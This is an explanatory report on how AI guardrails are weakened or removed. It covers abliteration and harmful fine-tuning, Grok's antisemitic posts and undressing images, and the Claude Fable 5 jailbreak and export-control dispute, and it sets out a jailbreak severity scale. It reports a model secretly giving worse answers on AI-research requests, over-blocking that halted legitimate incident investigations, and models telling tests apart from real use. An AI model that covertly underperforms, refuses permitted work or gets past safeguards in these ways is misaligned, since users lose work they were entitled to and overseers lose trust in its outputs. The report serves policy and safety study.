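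Defenders sometimes have a practical reason to want looser guardrails. When Hugging Face investigated the July break-in by OpenAI's agents, closed models including Claude Opus and Fable blocked some of its work because their guardrails misclassified the investigation as an attack. The company used open-weight models instead, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Yacine Jernite, who heads Hugging Face's work on machine learning and society, argues that "abliterated", meaning stripped of refusals, shouldn't be equated with "harmful", since a refusal can also prevent legitimate work.

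Jernite has a point, but an altered model is no better than the original at telling the investigator from the attacker, and it answers both. Because it runs outside the developer's control, the developer also can't loosen guardrails for the investigator alone, the way OpenAI does with Daybreak Blue.

### Retraining a model to stop refusing

A user can also weaken refusals by training a model further on new examples, a process called fine-tuning. Users can fine-tune open-weight models themselves, and several companies sell fine-tuning as a service for closed models. The customer uploads examples, and the company trains a private version of the model on its own computers. Businesses use these services to teach a model their writing style or a specialised task.

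Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that retraining OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than $0.20, was enough to weaken its guardrails. Harmless training data also weakened refusals, though less. A company can therefore loosen a guardrail by accident when it trains a customer-service assistant on ordinary conversations. It may not notice unless it repeats its safety tests afterwards.

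The companies that sell retraining have since added checks on the examples customers upload. In *Jailbreak-Tuning*, Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) still retrained models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to answer detailed questions about weapons and cyberattacks. Their study predates Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so it doesn't show whether the current services have the same weakness.

A company can control paid retraining more easily than changes to a downloaded model. It can inspect the training examples, test the retrained model and keep a separate classifier running in front of it. It can also delete the retrained model and ban the customer. These controls depend on the company detecting misuse. A customer may avoid detection by hiding the purpose of the training data, because intent is hard to judge here, as it is with other guardrails.

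### Can developers make the change harder?

Developers can try to train a model to resist later tampering by simulating attempts to remove its guardrails and adjusting the model so that those attempts fail. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) reported promising results in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. But Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, found that modest changes to how an attacker retrains the model could defeat this kind of protection. The developer has to finish the defence before release, after which an attacker can try as many variations as their resources allow.

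Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that removing a model's refusals exposes less. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) filtered text related to biological threats from the data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of such text, far more than earlier defences had withstood, and showed no loss in unrelated abilities. But they could still use dangerous information included in their input, so filtering protects much less once a model can search the web.

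OpenAI filtered the training data for its open-weight gpt-oss models, according to the Irish Times. Kawin Ethayarajh, who teaches applied AI at the University of Chicago's business school, warned that this could make a model "naive" and unable to tell when someone is using it maliciously. His objection applies most to a model that still refuses harmful requests, because it needs some understanding of a threat to recognise it. Once someone has removed the refusals, recognising a threat no longer protects anyone, but filtering still might, because the model may lack the knowledge needed to help.

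Filtering training data is also poorly suited to cybersecurity. A developer can remove specialised biology papers and still have a useful general assistant, but much of the knowledge a model needs to attack software is the same programming knowledge it needs to write and repair code.

Google told the Financial Times that abliteration is a known challenge for all open models and that it tests its own models rigorously before launch. A person close to Meta said the company doesn't release versions that pose a "catastrophic" risk unless it finds sufficient mitigations. Testing before release makes sense when guardrails can be removed, as long as the tests cover what the model can do without them.

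Tech Against Terrorism wants developers to make models harder to abliterate before releasing them, and it wants public repositories to ban stripped models. Jernite said some of the report's recommendations were incompatible with open research and could make the wider ecosystem less safe. Hugging Face has joined Base Labs and Goodfire AI in a project to develop and publish methods for training, testing and monitoring safer open-weight models. Banning stripped models from repositories would make them harder to find, but it couldn't recall copies people already have or stop them from making new ones.

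### How new instructions changed Grok in July 2025

A company can loosen a closed model's guardrails without retraining it. In early July 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, added a line to Grok's public system prompt telling it not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. On July 8, Grok's account on the social network X posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts and removed the line.

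On July 12, xAI apologised and gave a more specific cause. It said an update to the software around the model had been active for 16 hours and had brought back old instructions. These told Grok not to be afraid of offending people and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. According to the company, this led the model to echo extremist posts by users. The underlying model had not changed.

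xAI's account of which instruction caused the posts is plausible because a system prompt influences every answer, and text from X was part of the model's input. But outsiders couldn't verify it because they couldn't rerun the system with and without each instruction. The instructions themselves show that the company wanted less cautious answers, and Musk had complained in June that Grok was "parroting legacy media". Neither shows that anyone at xAI wanted the posts that followed.

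A company can change a system prompt in minutes and quickly reverse it. But it may treat the change as an edit to the product's tone and skip the tests it would run on a new model.

### Grok's image editing

The second Grok scandal involved a product feature. In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok to undress people in photographs, and its account posted the altered images publicly. Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* reports on a study by the research group AI Forensics of 50,000 posts mentioning Grok between December 25 and January 1. In the study, 53% of the images contained people in "minimal attire". About 2% showed people whom Google's Gemini model classified as appearing to be 18 or younger. The study doesn't establish how many of the images were illegal or made without consent.

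Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes that Grok generated at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. Even a much lower number would be a serious failure, but this overstates how certain the figure is. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated it by examining a sample and extrapolating to all the images Grok had posted. The estimate covers sexualised images that appeared to show children, which isn't a legal classification.

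In January, X and xAI restricted image tools in the Grok account to paying subscribers, which reduced the number of people who could use them but did not change what the tools could do. X also said it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis. That block covered paying users too, but it applied only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal", according to Crowell & Moring's *UK Regulators Move to Curb AI Nudification Tools*. The company could evidently restrict the feature, but it chose to base where it did so on local law.

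The limits did not fully work. Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualised images of people even when users said those people hadn't consented, according to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*. By October 2026 the company, now called SpaceXAI, had added limits for UK users of the separate Grok app, including a block on pornographic content.

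Ofcom, the UK's media regulator, opened an investigation into X on January 12. California's Department of Justice, the European Commission and the UK's data regulator also began inquiries. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that the British case was still open on October 14, with no findings against the company. Ofcom narrowed the case that day to X's duties on illegal content. It set aside the duties on protecting children from harmful content because X had fixed a fault in its age checks that was not directly related to the Grok reports. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

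The European case was also undecided when Vergnolle wrote in early December. EU law requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services each year. X did not mention Grok in any of its three reports, and in one it classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X or closely enough related that X should have included it. If the Commission disagrees, a platform could keep a chatbot out of its risk assessment by treating it as a separate service.

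The scandal led to an EU ban on AI tools that make sexualised images of identifiable people without their consent, which took effect in December. Axadle's *EU Ban on Sexualized AI Deepfakes Takes Effect* reports that the Commission asked Apple, Google and Meta how they were protecting users. Vergnolle questions whether more rules will help if regulators don't enforce the ones they have.

Vergnolle writes that Grok's guardrails "were removed, or never built", for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. A company that removes a working guardrail knows what it had, while one that launches a feature without a guardrail may not have considered the misuse. The Washington Post, which Vergnolle cites, found internal documents indicating that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. xAI had also openly offered a "spicy" mode for sexual content since August 2025. French prosecutors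 suspect that Musk encouraged the controversy to raise X's value, but the small safety team alone would be enough to explain poor guardrails.

### Older models that stay on sale

A company can also leave a weaker guardrail in use by continuing to sell an old model. TechCrunch reported in August 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released that February, produced content the company forbids. Newer Claude models had replaced it as the flagship, but customers could still buy access. Anthropic still offered it as a legacy model on November 7 and would not retire it before February 5, 2027, according to *Claude Opus 4.6* (Dubach, 2026).

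Anthropic had known about some of the model's weaknesses from the start. In a report released that February, it said Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were more susceptible to harmful misuse in certain computer-use settings. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) adds that the models had knowingly given small amounts of help towards chemical weapons in these tests. Anthropic considered the overall risk low but not negligible. The TechCrunch finding concerns a different kind of failure.

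An old model can become the weak point even if nobody loosens its guardrails. When a developer improves refusal training for a new model, customers who stay with the old one don't benefit. For example, the improved resistance to prompt injection that Anthropic measured in Opus 5 doesn't protect anyone still using Opus 4.8. A company can put a newer classifier in front of an old model, but retraining the model would change its behavior for customers who chose to stay with it.

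The main commercial reason for keeping old models available is probably that a business that has built software around one model needs time to test a replacement, and a sudden withdrawal could break its product. Anthropic has given other reasons for keeping Claude Opus 3 available after retiring it in January 2026. It said many users and researchers found the model particularly compelling, and that it wanted to act on preferences the model had expressed in "retirement interviews". Applying those reasons to Opus 4.6 would be a guess.

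A developer could limit the risk of an old model by offering it only to existing customers or by using a classifier to block the most dangerous subjects. Either measure would preserve most of the reasons for keeping the model, although some existing customers might be looking for weak guardrails.

### When almost every block is a mistake

Complaints about over-blocking give companies a reason to loosen guardrails that work well. Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. A filter catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the others:

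- harmful requests blocked: 100 × 0.99 = 99
- harmless requests blocked: 999,900 × 0.005 ≈ 5,000
- share of blocks that are mistakes: 5,000 / (5,000 + 99) ≈ 98%

The filter misjudges few harmless requests and few harmful ones, yet about 98% of the people it blocks have done nothing wrong. This is because harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by almost 10,000 to one. The company hears from many of the 5,000 people blocked by mistake and usually learns nothing about the attack it prevented.

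Suppose the company raises the threshold for blocking, so that the filter catches only 90% of harmful requests but wrongly blocks just 0.05% of harmless ones.

| Filter | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked | Share of blocks that are mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 1 | about 5,000 | 98% |
| Looser | 10 | about 500 | 85% |

The looser filter annoys about 4,500 fewer people but lets nine more harmful requests through, or one for every 500 people. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the subject of the requests. Few companies would annoy 500 customers to stop one rude joke, but many would do so to stop one serious attempt at a biological weapon. A company can't decide based on the number of users who complain, because that number is the same in both cases.

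The share of blocks that are mistakes also depends on how common harmful requests are. If 10,000 of the million were harmful, the strict filter would block 9,900 of them and about 4,950 harmless ones, so only a third of its blocks would be mistakes. This is one advantage of checking traffic in two stages, as Anthropic does, because the second check handles a group of requests in which harm is much more common.

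Users' objections can change a guardrail quickly. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that the day after Fable 5's public launch in June, Anthropic reversed a policy that secretly limited the model's usefulness for AI research. Researchers and developers had accused the company of "secret sabotage". Much of the anger was about the secrecy, so the reversal is only partly a response to the strictness of the limits. Anthropic later enlarged Fable 5's safety margin after a jailbreak, so pressure from users doesn't always lead to looser guardrails.

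Guardrails also cost money to run. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI took on that cost after a serious incident, but a company under pressure to cut prices has a reason to spend less on monitoring.

### Does competition weaken guardrails?

OpenAI has put the possibility in writing. Its Preparedness Framework sets out how it handles models that could cause severe harm, for example through biological weapons or cyberattacks. In April 2025, the company added a clause about rivals. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable guardrails, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first have to meet four conditions:

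- confirm rigorously that the risk landscape has actually changed
- acknowledge the adjustment publicly
- judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- keep its own guardrails more protective than the rival's

The argument for the clause is that strict limits on OpenAI's model may mainly inconvenience its legitimate users if a rival's unguarded model already gives attackers what they need. Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the clause included Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on severe risks from AI.

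The fourth condition protects less than it seems to, because if a rival has almost no guardrails, OpenAI could weaken its own a great deal and still be more protective. The third condition is stricter, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met it. A second unguarded model could also add risk even if it is no more capable than the first, because it may be cheaper, easier to use or available to more people. The requirement to announce any adjustment is useful because it gives outsiders a chance to challenge OpenAI's judgment.

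OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, so the clause may be changed or removed. The clause also covers only severe harms, so it doesn't explain decisions about topics such as sexual content.

Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development if it lacked adequate guardrails for a more capable model. Anthropic changed the policy in February 2026, and Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the new version dropped this commitment. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company argues in the policy that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. In a risk report on its models, it also lists benefits of remaining at the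 frontier, such as making safer practices feasible and informing the public about AI.

Anthropic itself gave competition as a reason for this change. But the change concerns when the company would stop developing a model. It didn't switch off a classifier or alter what a released Claude model refuses. A company that feels less able to pause may eventually release a model with weaker guardrails than it otherwise would, but showing this would require separate evidence.

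The companies' behavior since then doesn't fit a simple race to the bottom. FAR.AI's tests in July found many universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and none for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so Anthropic and OpenAI had not lowered their guardrails to a rival's level. OpenAI later paused work on its most capable models. In a statement reported in December, it said the pause had hurt it competitively and that it had acted without knowing whether other companies applied comparable standards. It called for shared standards so that more cautious developers wouldn't be at a disadvantage.

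A company that wants rivals to accept the same rules has a reason to stress the disadvantages of caution, and OpenAI did not quantify them in its statement. Still, the complaint is consistent with both written policies. OpenAI and Anthropic each say that how much they can do for safety depends partly on what their competitors do, so their commitments are weakest when a less careful rival is close behind.

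## Why was Claude Fable 5 withdrawn over a jailbreak, and what changed?

Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 on June 12, 2026, three days after releasing it. The US government had barred foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign. The order came after Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to look for software flaws in a way its classifiers should have blocked. Anthropic and US officials disagreed about how dangerous this was, and neither side has published enough evidence to settle it. The model returned on July 1 with a stricter classifier, which also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

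### One model in two versions

On June 9, Anthropic released the same underlying model as two products. Mythos 5 has fewer guardrails, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers through a program called Project Glasswing. Fable 5 was for the public. When its classifiers flagged a request on a subject such as cybersecurity or biology, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. Anthropic said in its launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), that this switch happened in under 5% of sessions on average and would sometimes affect harmless requests.

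Passing a request to a weaker model is gentler than refusing it, because the user still gets an answer, and someone making a harmful request gets only the help the weaker model can give. But if the classifiers miss a request, the full model receives it. Anthropic had also trained Fable 5 to decline dangerous requests, and the company kept customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks. In the month before launch, it doubled the number of staff working on these guardrails. According to ITPro's *Anthropic just launched Claude Fable 5, its first Mythos-class AI model*, the company said that outsiders in a bug bounty found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing.

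Anthropic handled requests about building cutting-edge AI differently. Fable 5 deliberately gave worse answers to them, according to *Behold Mythos!*, a summary of the launch from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Anthropic disclosed this in the system card but didn't tell users when an answer had been weakened. A hidden limit is harder to work around because users get no refusals to learn from. But researchers couldn't tell whether a bad answer was deliberate or a mistake, which made even good answers on the subject less useful. Anthropic reversed the policy the day after launch.

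### Why the classifiers block harmless requests

Anthropic blocks a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests because its classifiers make mistakes. If it set the threshold exactly where it thinks harm begins, small errors would let harmful requests through. Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

For cybersecurity, the margin falls mostly within one of the four classes into which Anthropic sorts requests.

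| Class | Why a request belongs there | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | It helps attackers far more than defenders | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Security professionals do it, but it imitates an attack | Breaking into a system during an authorized test | Block until Anthropic can limit access to trusted users |
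| Low-risk dual use | It serves defence more than attack | Scanning publicly accessible systems | Allow many requests, but block a large share as the safety margin |
| Benign | It improves security with little chance of abuse | Debugging, analysing logs, responding to an attack | Allow, apart from mistakes |

Anthropic tries to block Fable 5 from finding software flaws that other widely available models can't find, but considers it beneficial to let the model find and fix the rest. The boundary between blocked and allowed dual-use work therefore moves as other companies' models improve. It is also hard to apply, because a request to check a program for flaws doesn't show how hard they will be to find.

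The margin also affects how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) distinguishes three kinds:

- A minor jailbreak gets an answer that the classifier would have blocked only as a precaution, or sometimes one that is ambiguous.
- A narrow harmful jailbreak gets one specific kind of dangerous help and little else.
- A universal jailbreak opens up a whole class of harmful behavior.

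If the classifier has a wide margin, an attacker can get past it and still receive nothing dangerous. The company considers all jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by June 30 to be minor.

An AI researcher made one of the early jailbreak claims in a public post. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the post showed only a way to coax Fable 5 into continuing after it had declined, not a jailbreak of its safety systems. The company said a true jailbreak would have to get past its core guardrails and give meaningful help with something like a biological weapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. That definition is much stricter than the usual one. Refusal training is also a guardrail, so the researcher could have jailbroken the model's refusals without defeating the separate classifiers.

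### How Amazon's findings led to the order

Researchers testing Fable 5 at Amazon, which sells access to Claude through its cloud service, found prompts that got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Amazon reportedly told Anthropic first, according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*.

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then called the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and other officials, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by SiliconANGLE (2026). He reportedly told them that the researchers had used Fable 5 to obtain "information that could be used in cyberattacks". ITPro adds that Jassy's concerns were reportedly about the abilities of leading models in general, not Anthropic's in particular.

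In Reuters' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US crackdown, source says* (2026), an Amazon spokesperson said governments often ask for the company's advice on security risks and that it doesn't share the details. Amazon did not confirm that it had spoken to officials about Anthropic.

Officials asked the National Security Agency about the findings and felt they had "proof", according to *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026). They urged Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for more time and information but didn't commit to withdrawing it, and Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision". David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote the next day that Amodei had "refused" to fix the jailbreak or take the model down. Another official called export controls "a last resort after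 begging them for hours", quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

Anthropic's side gives a different account. According to IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide*, a source familiar with the company told Fortune that Anthropic had 90 minutes to remove the model and had heard nothing earlier about a national security threat. Both accounts could be partly true if the early calls were about a jailbreak and the 90 minutes began with a formal demand. Both accounts come largely from unnamed people with a reason to defend their own side.

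Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12. It was an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a single company privately that it needs an export licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic now needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including its own foreign employees. The department has often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. But Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented because it covered every foreign national, including those living in the United States.

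Although the letter didn't require Anthropic to cut off Americans, the company suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality at login. Its other models stayed available.

### What reasons did the government give?

Anthropic published its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that evening. The company said the letter gave no details of the security concern, but its "understanding" was that officials had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5. It also believed it had found the report behind the order. Anthropic was inferring this, but Sacks confirmed the main part when he wrote publicly about the jailbreak.

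It is much less clear why officials considered the jailbreak serious. The government did not publish the letter or a technical assessment. In July, members of Congress questioned Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department bureau in charge of export controls. S&P Global (2026) reports that he declined to confirm or deny Jassy's involvement, and said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's AI testing centre. He said other agencies had not formally reviewed the order and didn't need to.

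Some people suspected that the government had singled out Anthropic. The Department of War had labelled the company a supply-chain risk in February, after disputes over AI regulation and the use of its technology in surveillance and autonomous weapons. The government's refusal to explain the order encouraged this suspicion, but the earlier dispute isn't evidence of why officials acted in June. Officials also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). That fits a general concern about powerful models better than it fits a decision to single out Anthropic, although the request to OpenAI was much milder than a ban.

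### How dangerous was the bypass?

Anthropic argued that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. On June 12, it described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and said the flaws were minor and already known. On June 30, it reported that in its own tests, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws. All eight models it tested, including the small and inexpensive Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of an exploit.

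Katie Moussouris, who runs the cybersecurity firm Luta Security, supported Anthropic after reading Amazon's findings. "It's not a jailbreak," she wrote, as quoted in *'It's not a jailbreak'* (Ma, 2026). She called the method "Defense Oriented Prompting" and said defenders need these abilities. She is an outside expert, but Anthropic had shown her the paper. She also did not report repeating the tests on weaker models, so that comparison is still Anthropic's own.

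If weaker models can reproduce everything in Amazon's report, those answers gave an attacker no advantage, but the same prompts might still have gotten more from Fable 5 on harder code. Anthropic says the technique opened up only one harmless kind of behavior, but an outsider would need the prompts and access to the model to check this. The demonstration of an exploit is the most awkward part of Anthropic's case. Its own list puts exploit development in the high-risk class, so calling the bypass minor depends on how easy the exploit was to write.

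AISI's finding sounds more serious. After two more days of dedicated testing, it had extended a jailbreak to "sometimes allow for multiple steps of malicious agentic tool-calls", according to SiliconANGLE. Such calls are hard to describe as a routine defensive task, though "sometimes" suggests that the method was unreliable. It isn't clear whether AISI's work influenced the US order.

The government's case is easier to understand from the model's abilities than from the flaws in Amazon's report. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 is the same model with stronger guardrails. A bypass found within days of release is a reason to worry about what someone might find next, even if the first results are harmless. But to evaluate that risk, officials would have to show how much the technique could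 get the model to do, and they have not published such an evaluation.

Anthropic also warned that government recalls over every narrow jailbreak "would essentially halt all new model deployments" by leading companies. The warning is plausible, since AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested by December 2025. However, officials never announced such a standard, and Sacks's complaint was partly about how Anthropic responded to the jailbreak. A rule that gave companies a reasonable time to fix a jailbreak would halt far fewer releases. The government left unclear how severe a jailbreak had to be to warrant a recall and how long a company would have to fix it.

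Even people worried about the model could object to export controls. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, called them "very poorly suited" to the aim in the Financial Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026). She pointed out that allied governments were supposed to be using the technology for cyber defence then. Nationality is also a poor proxy for intent. If Anthropic had been able to check passports, an American criminal could have kept using the bypass while the company's British engineers lost access.

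According to Ma, Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned on X that AI companies might become less willing in the longer term to discuss possible weaknesses with the government, since Anthropic's openness seemed to have backfired. Companies might also keep more models to themselves.

### The return and its conditions

On June 26, the government let a set of US organizations use Mythos 5 again. Four days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. He cited an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, meaning the risk that they would reach people who shouldn't have them. But Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* said it wasn't clear what specific changes had persuaded officials.

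According to Sobhan's account of Lutnick's letter, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The department can bring back the controls if Anthropic breaks these commitments or circumstances change.

Anthropic had also trained a new classifier with the government's help. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, and that the few answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. The 99% figure is Anthropic's own measurement and covers only this technique, not jailbreaks in general.

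Anthropic writes that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new guardrails and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". CAISI doesn't appear to have published this view. If Anthropic has reported it accurately, the government's testers thought highly of the guardrails that the government had considered inadequate on June 12. Both views could be right, because even an exceptionally strong guardrail might not be enough for an exceptionally capable model. FAR.AI's independent testing gives some support to the claim that the guardrails are strong, since it found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 in July.

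The fix made an existing problem worse. Anthropic had said on June 12 that many users already found Fable 5's guardrails too broad. It now warned that the new classifier would flag more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging and send them to Opus 4.8. A programmer who pays for Fable 5 may therefore be switched to the weaker Opus 4.8 partway through a job, although the user is told when this happens.

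Mistakes like these can matter during an emergency, as when Fable 5 blocked part of Hugging Face's investigation in July. Anthropic classifies log analysis and responding to an attack as benign, so the classifiers should have allowed this kind of work.

Anthropic has since narrowed the safety margin for biology requests. Its report *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says that an updated classifier blocks many fewer harmless biology requests than the one used at launch. The update doesn't help programmers, whose requests go through the cybersecurity classifiers.

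### A scale for rating jailbreaks

Part of the dispute arose because the industry had no agreed way to rate a jailbreak. Security teams have long used a common scoring system for ordinary software flaws, so a company and a government can at least refer to the same score when they discuss one. In July, Anthropic published a draft of a similar system for jailbreaks, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale. It runs from CJS-0 (informational only) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

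The level depends on scores for four questions, which the draft calls axes.

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain: how far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Other available tools can do the same | It produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth: how many kinds of attack does it work for? | It works on a single flaw | It works across many targets or types of attack |
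| Ease of weaponization: how much effort does it take to turn the technique into an attack? | It needs skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second attempt |
| Discoverability: how easily can an attacker learn the technique? | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted researcher has kept it secret | It is already public |

Capability gain concerns skill at hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns skill at getting answers out of a language model. A jailbreak could therefore help an expert hacker enormously and still take weeks of skilled prompting to use.

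The four scores add up to an initial level unless the capability gain is zero. In that case, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used logging component that let attackers run their own code on affected servers. The flaw became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model that month and got it to find the flaw before any other tool could, the jailbreak would have been severe. The capability gain would have been large, because the attacker would have had a way into systems around the world that nobody yet knew to protect. A jailbreak that produced the same answer today would be rated CJS-0, because every security scanner already detects Log4Shell and the capability gain would be zero.

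The example also shows why the scale needs some room for judgment. A jailbreak that found only Log4Shell would score zero for breadth because it worked on a single flaw, even though that flaw put much of the internet at risk. Assessors can raise the calculated level when a single output is dangerous enough, such as a new and critical flaw in widely used software, or when the developer has no quick fix. They can never lower it, which limits a company's ability to play down a jailbreak of its own model.

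A company could still keep the calculated level low by choosing a favourable comparison. If Anthropic's tests of weaker models are right, Amazon's technique provided no capability gain and would be rated CJS-0. If the technique could have found flaws that those models miss, the level could have been much higher. With the scale, both sides would have had a specific claim to test in June, but they would still have needed to agree on who ran the test and which programs to use. Officials would also still have had to decide how much risk to accept.

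Jailbreaks are scored by comparison with existing tools, so the same jailbreak of Fable 5 gets a lower score as more capable models become widely available, even though attackers in general can do more. That is reasonable for deciding which jailbreak to fix first, but it would be misleading as a measure of how safe the world is.

Anthropic is developing the draft with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The published version was still labelled an early draft in late November 2026. Anthropic has also opened a program through which researchers can submit possible jailbreaks of Fable 5, and it promises to start putting temporary protections in place for the most severe ones as soon as it confirms their severity. It isn't clear how closely the Frontier Model Forum's framework for rating jailbreaks follows Anthropic's draft, or whether the US government will use either one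 to decide when a jailbreak justifies withdrawing a model.

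## Are minimal guardrails enough for broad release?

Limited guardrails can be enough for a model that gives attackers little they don't already have and whose mistakes people can easily reverse. They are much harder to justify for a model that can break into computer systems or act alone in a user's accounts. The law mostly leaves this judgment to developers. It requires them to publish plans and report incidents, but doesn't set a test their guardrails must pass.

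### What counts as minimal?

A developer can decide for itself which guardrails are enough to release a model. By 2025, twelve companies had published policies on severe risks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, but they wrote these policies themselves and can change them. In July 2026, customers could use both Grok 4.5 and Claude Fable 5, although FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for Grok and none for Fable.

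"Minimal" can also mean what the law requires, or the level of protection a model must show in a test. In July 2026, FAR.AI proposed a test of this kind, the Minimal Standard for Safeguards (Timm et al.). A model meets the standard if no known or easily found version of the listed jailbreaks reliably produces usable help with a cyberattack or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. FAR.AI chose this level because other developers already reach it with publicly described methods, such as monitoring the model's reasoning and running separate filters on its input and output.

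A model that fails the standard has weaknesses its developer could have fixed with known methods. Passing is less informative, because the standard tests only a sample of common attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems, or use it to decide which models need closer testing.

The standard leaves out much that matters for broad release. FAR.AI sends its requests to a chat interface without agent software, so a model could pass and still obey instructions hidden in an email. The test uses only fixed attacks. It also doesn't limit over-blocking, so a model that refused every request would pass. Even for biology, where companies have invested heavily, there is no agreed way to judge whether guardrails work or how much stronger they should become as models improve, according to *Towards a Common Standard for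 Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research group GovAI.

### Does release teach what tests cannot?

OpenAI has long defended iterative deployment, which means releasing models in steps, watching how people use them, and fixing what goes wrong. Its *Safety at every step* lists "real-world feedback" as one of the ways the company makes its AI safer. The argument assumes that public use exposes failures that tests miss, that early failures are small enough to tolerate, and that the company learns of them in time to fix them.

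Good evidence shows that tests miss failures. Within ten days of launching Bing Chat, Microsoft had learned that long conversations could confuse the chatbot. The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026 warns that results from tests before release don't reliably predict how a model will behave in use, and that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that speakers at a July meeting of researchers and officials said testers often use a small fraction of the computing power that goes into real deployments.

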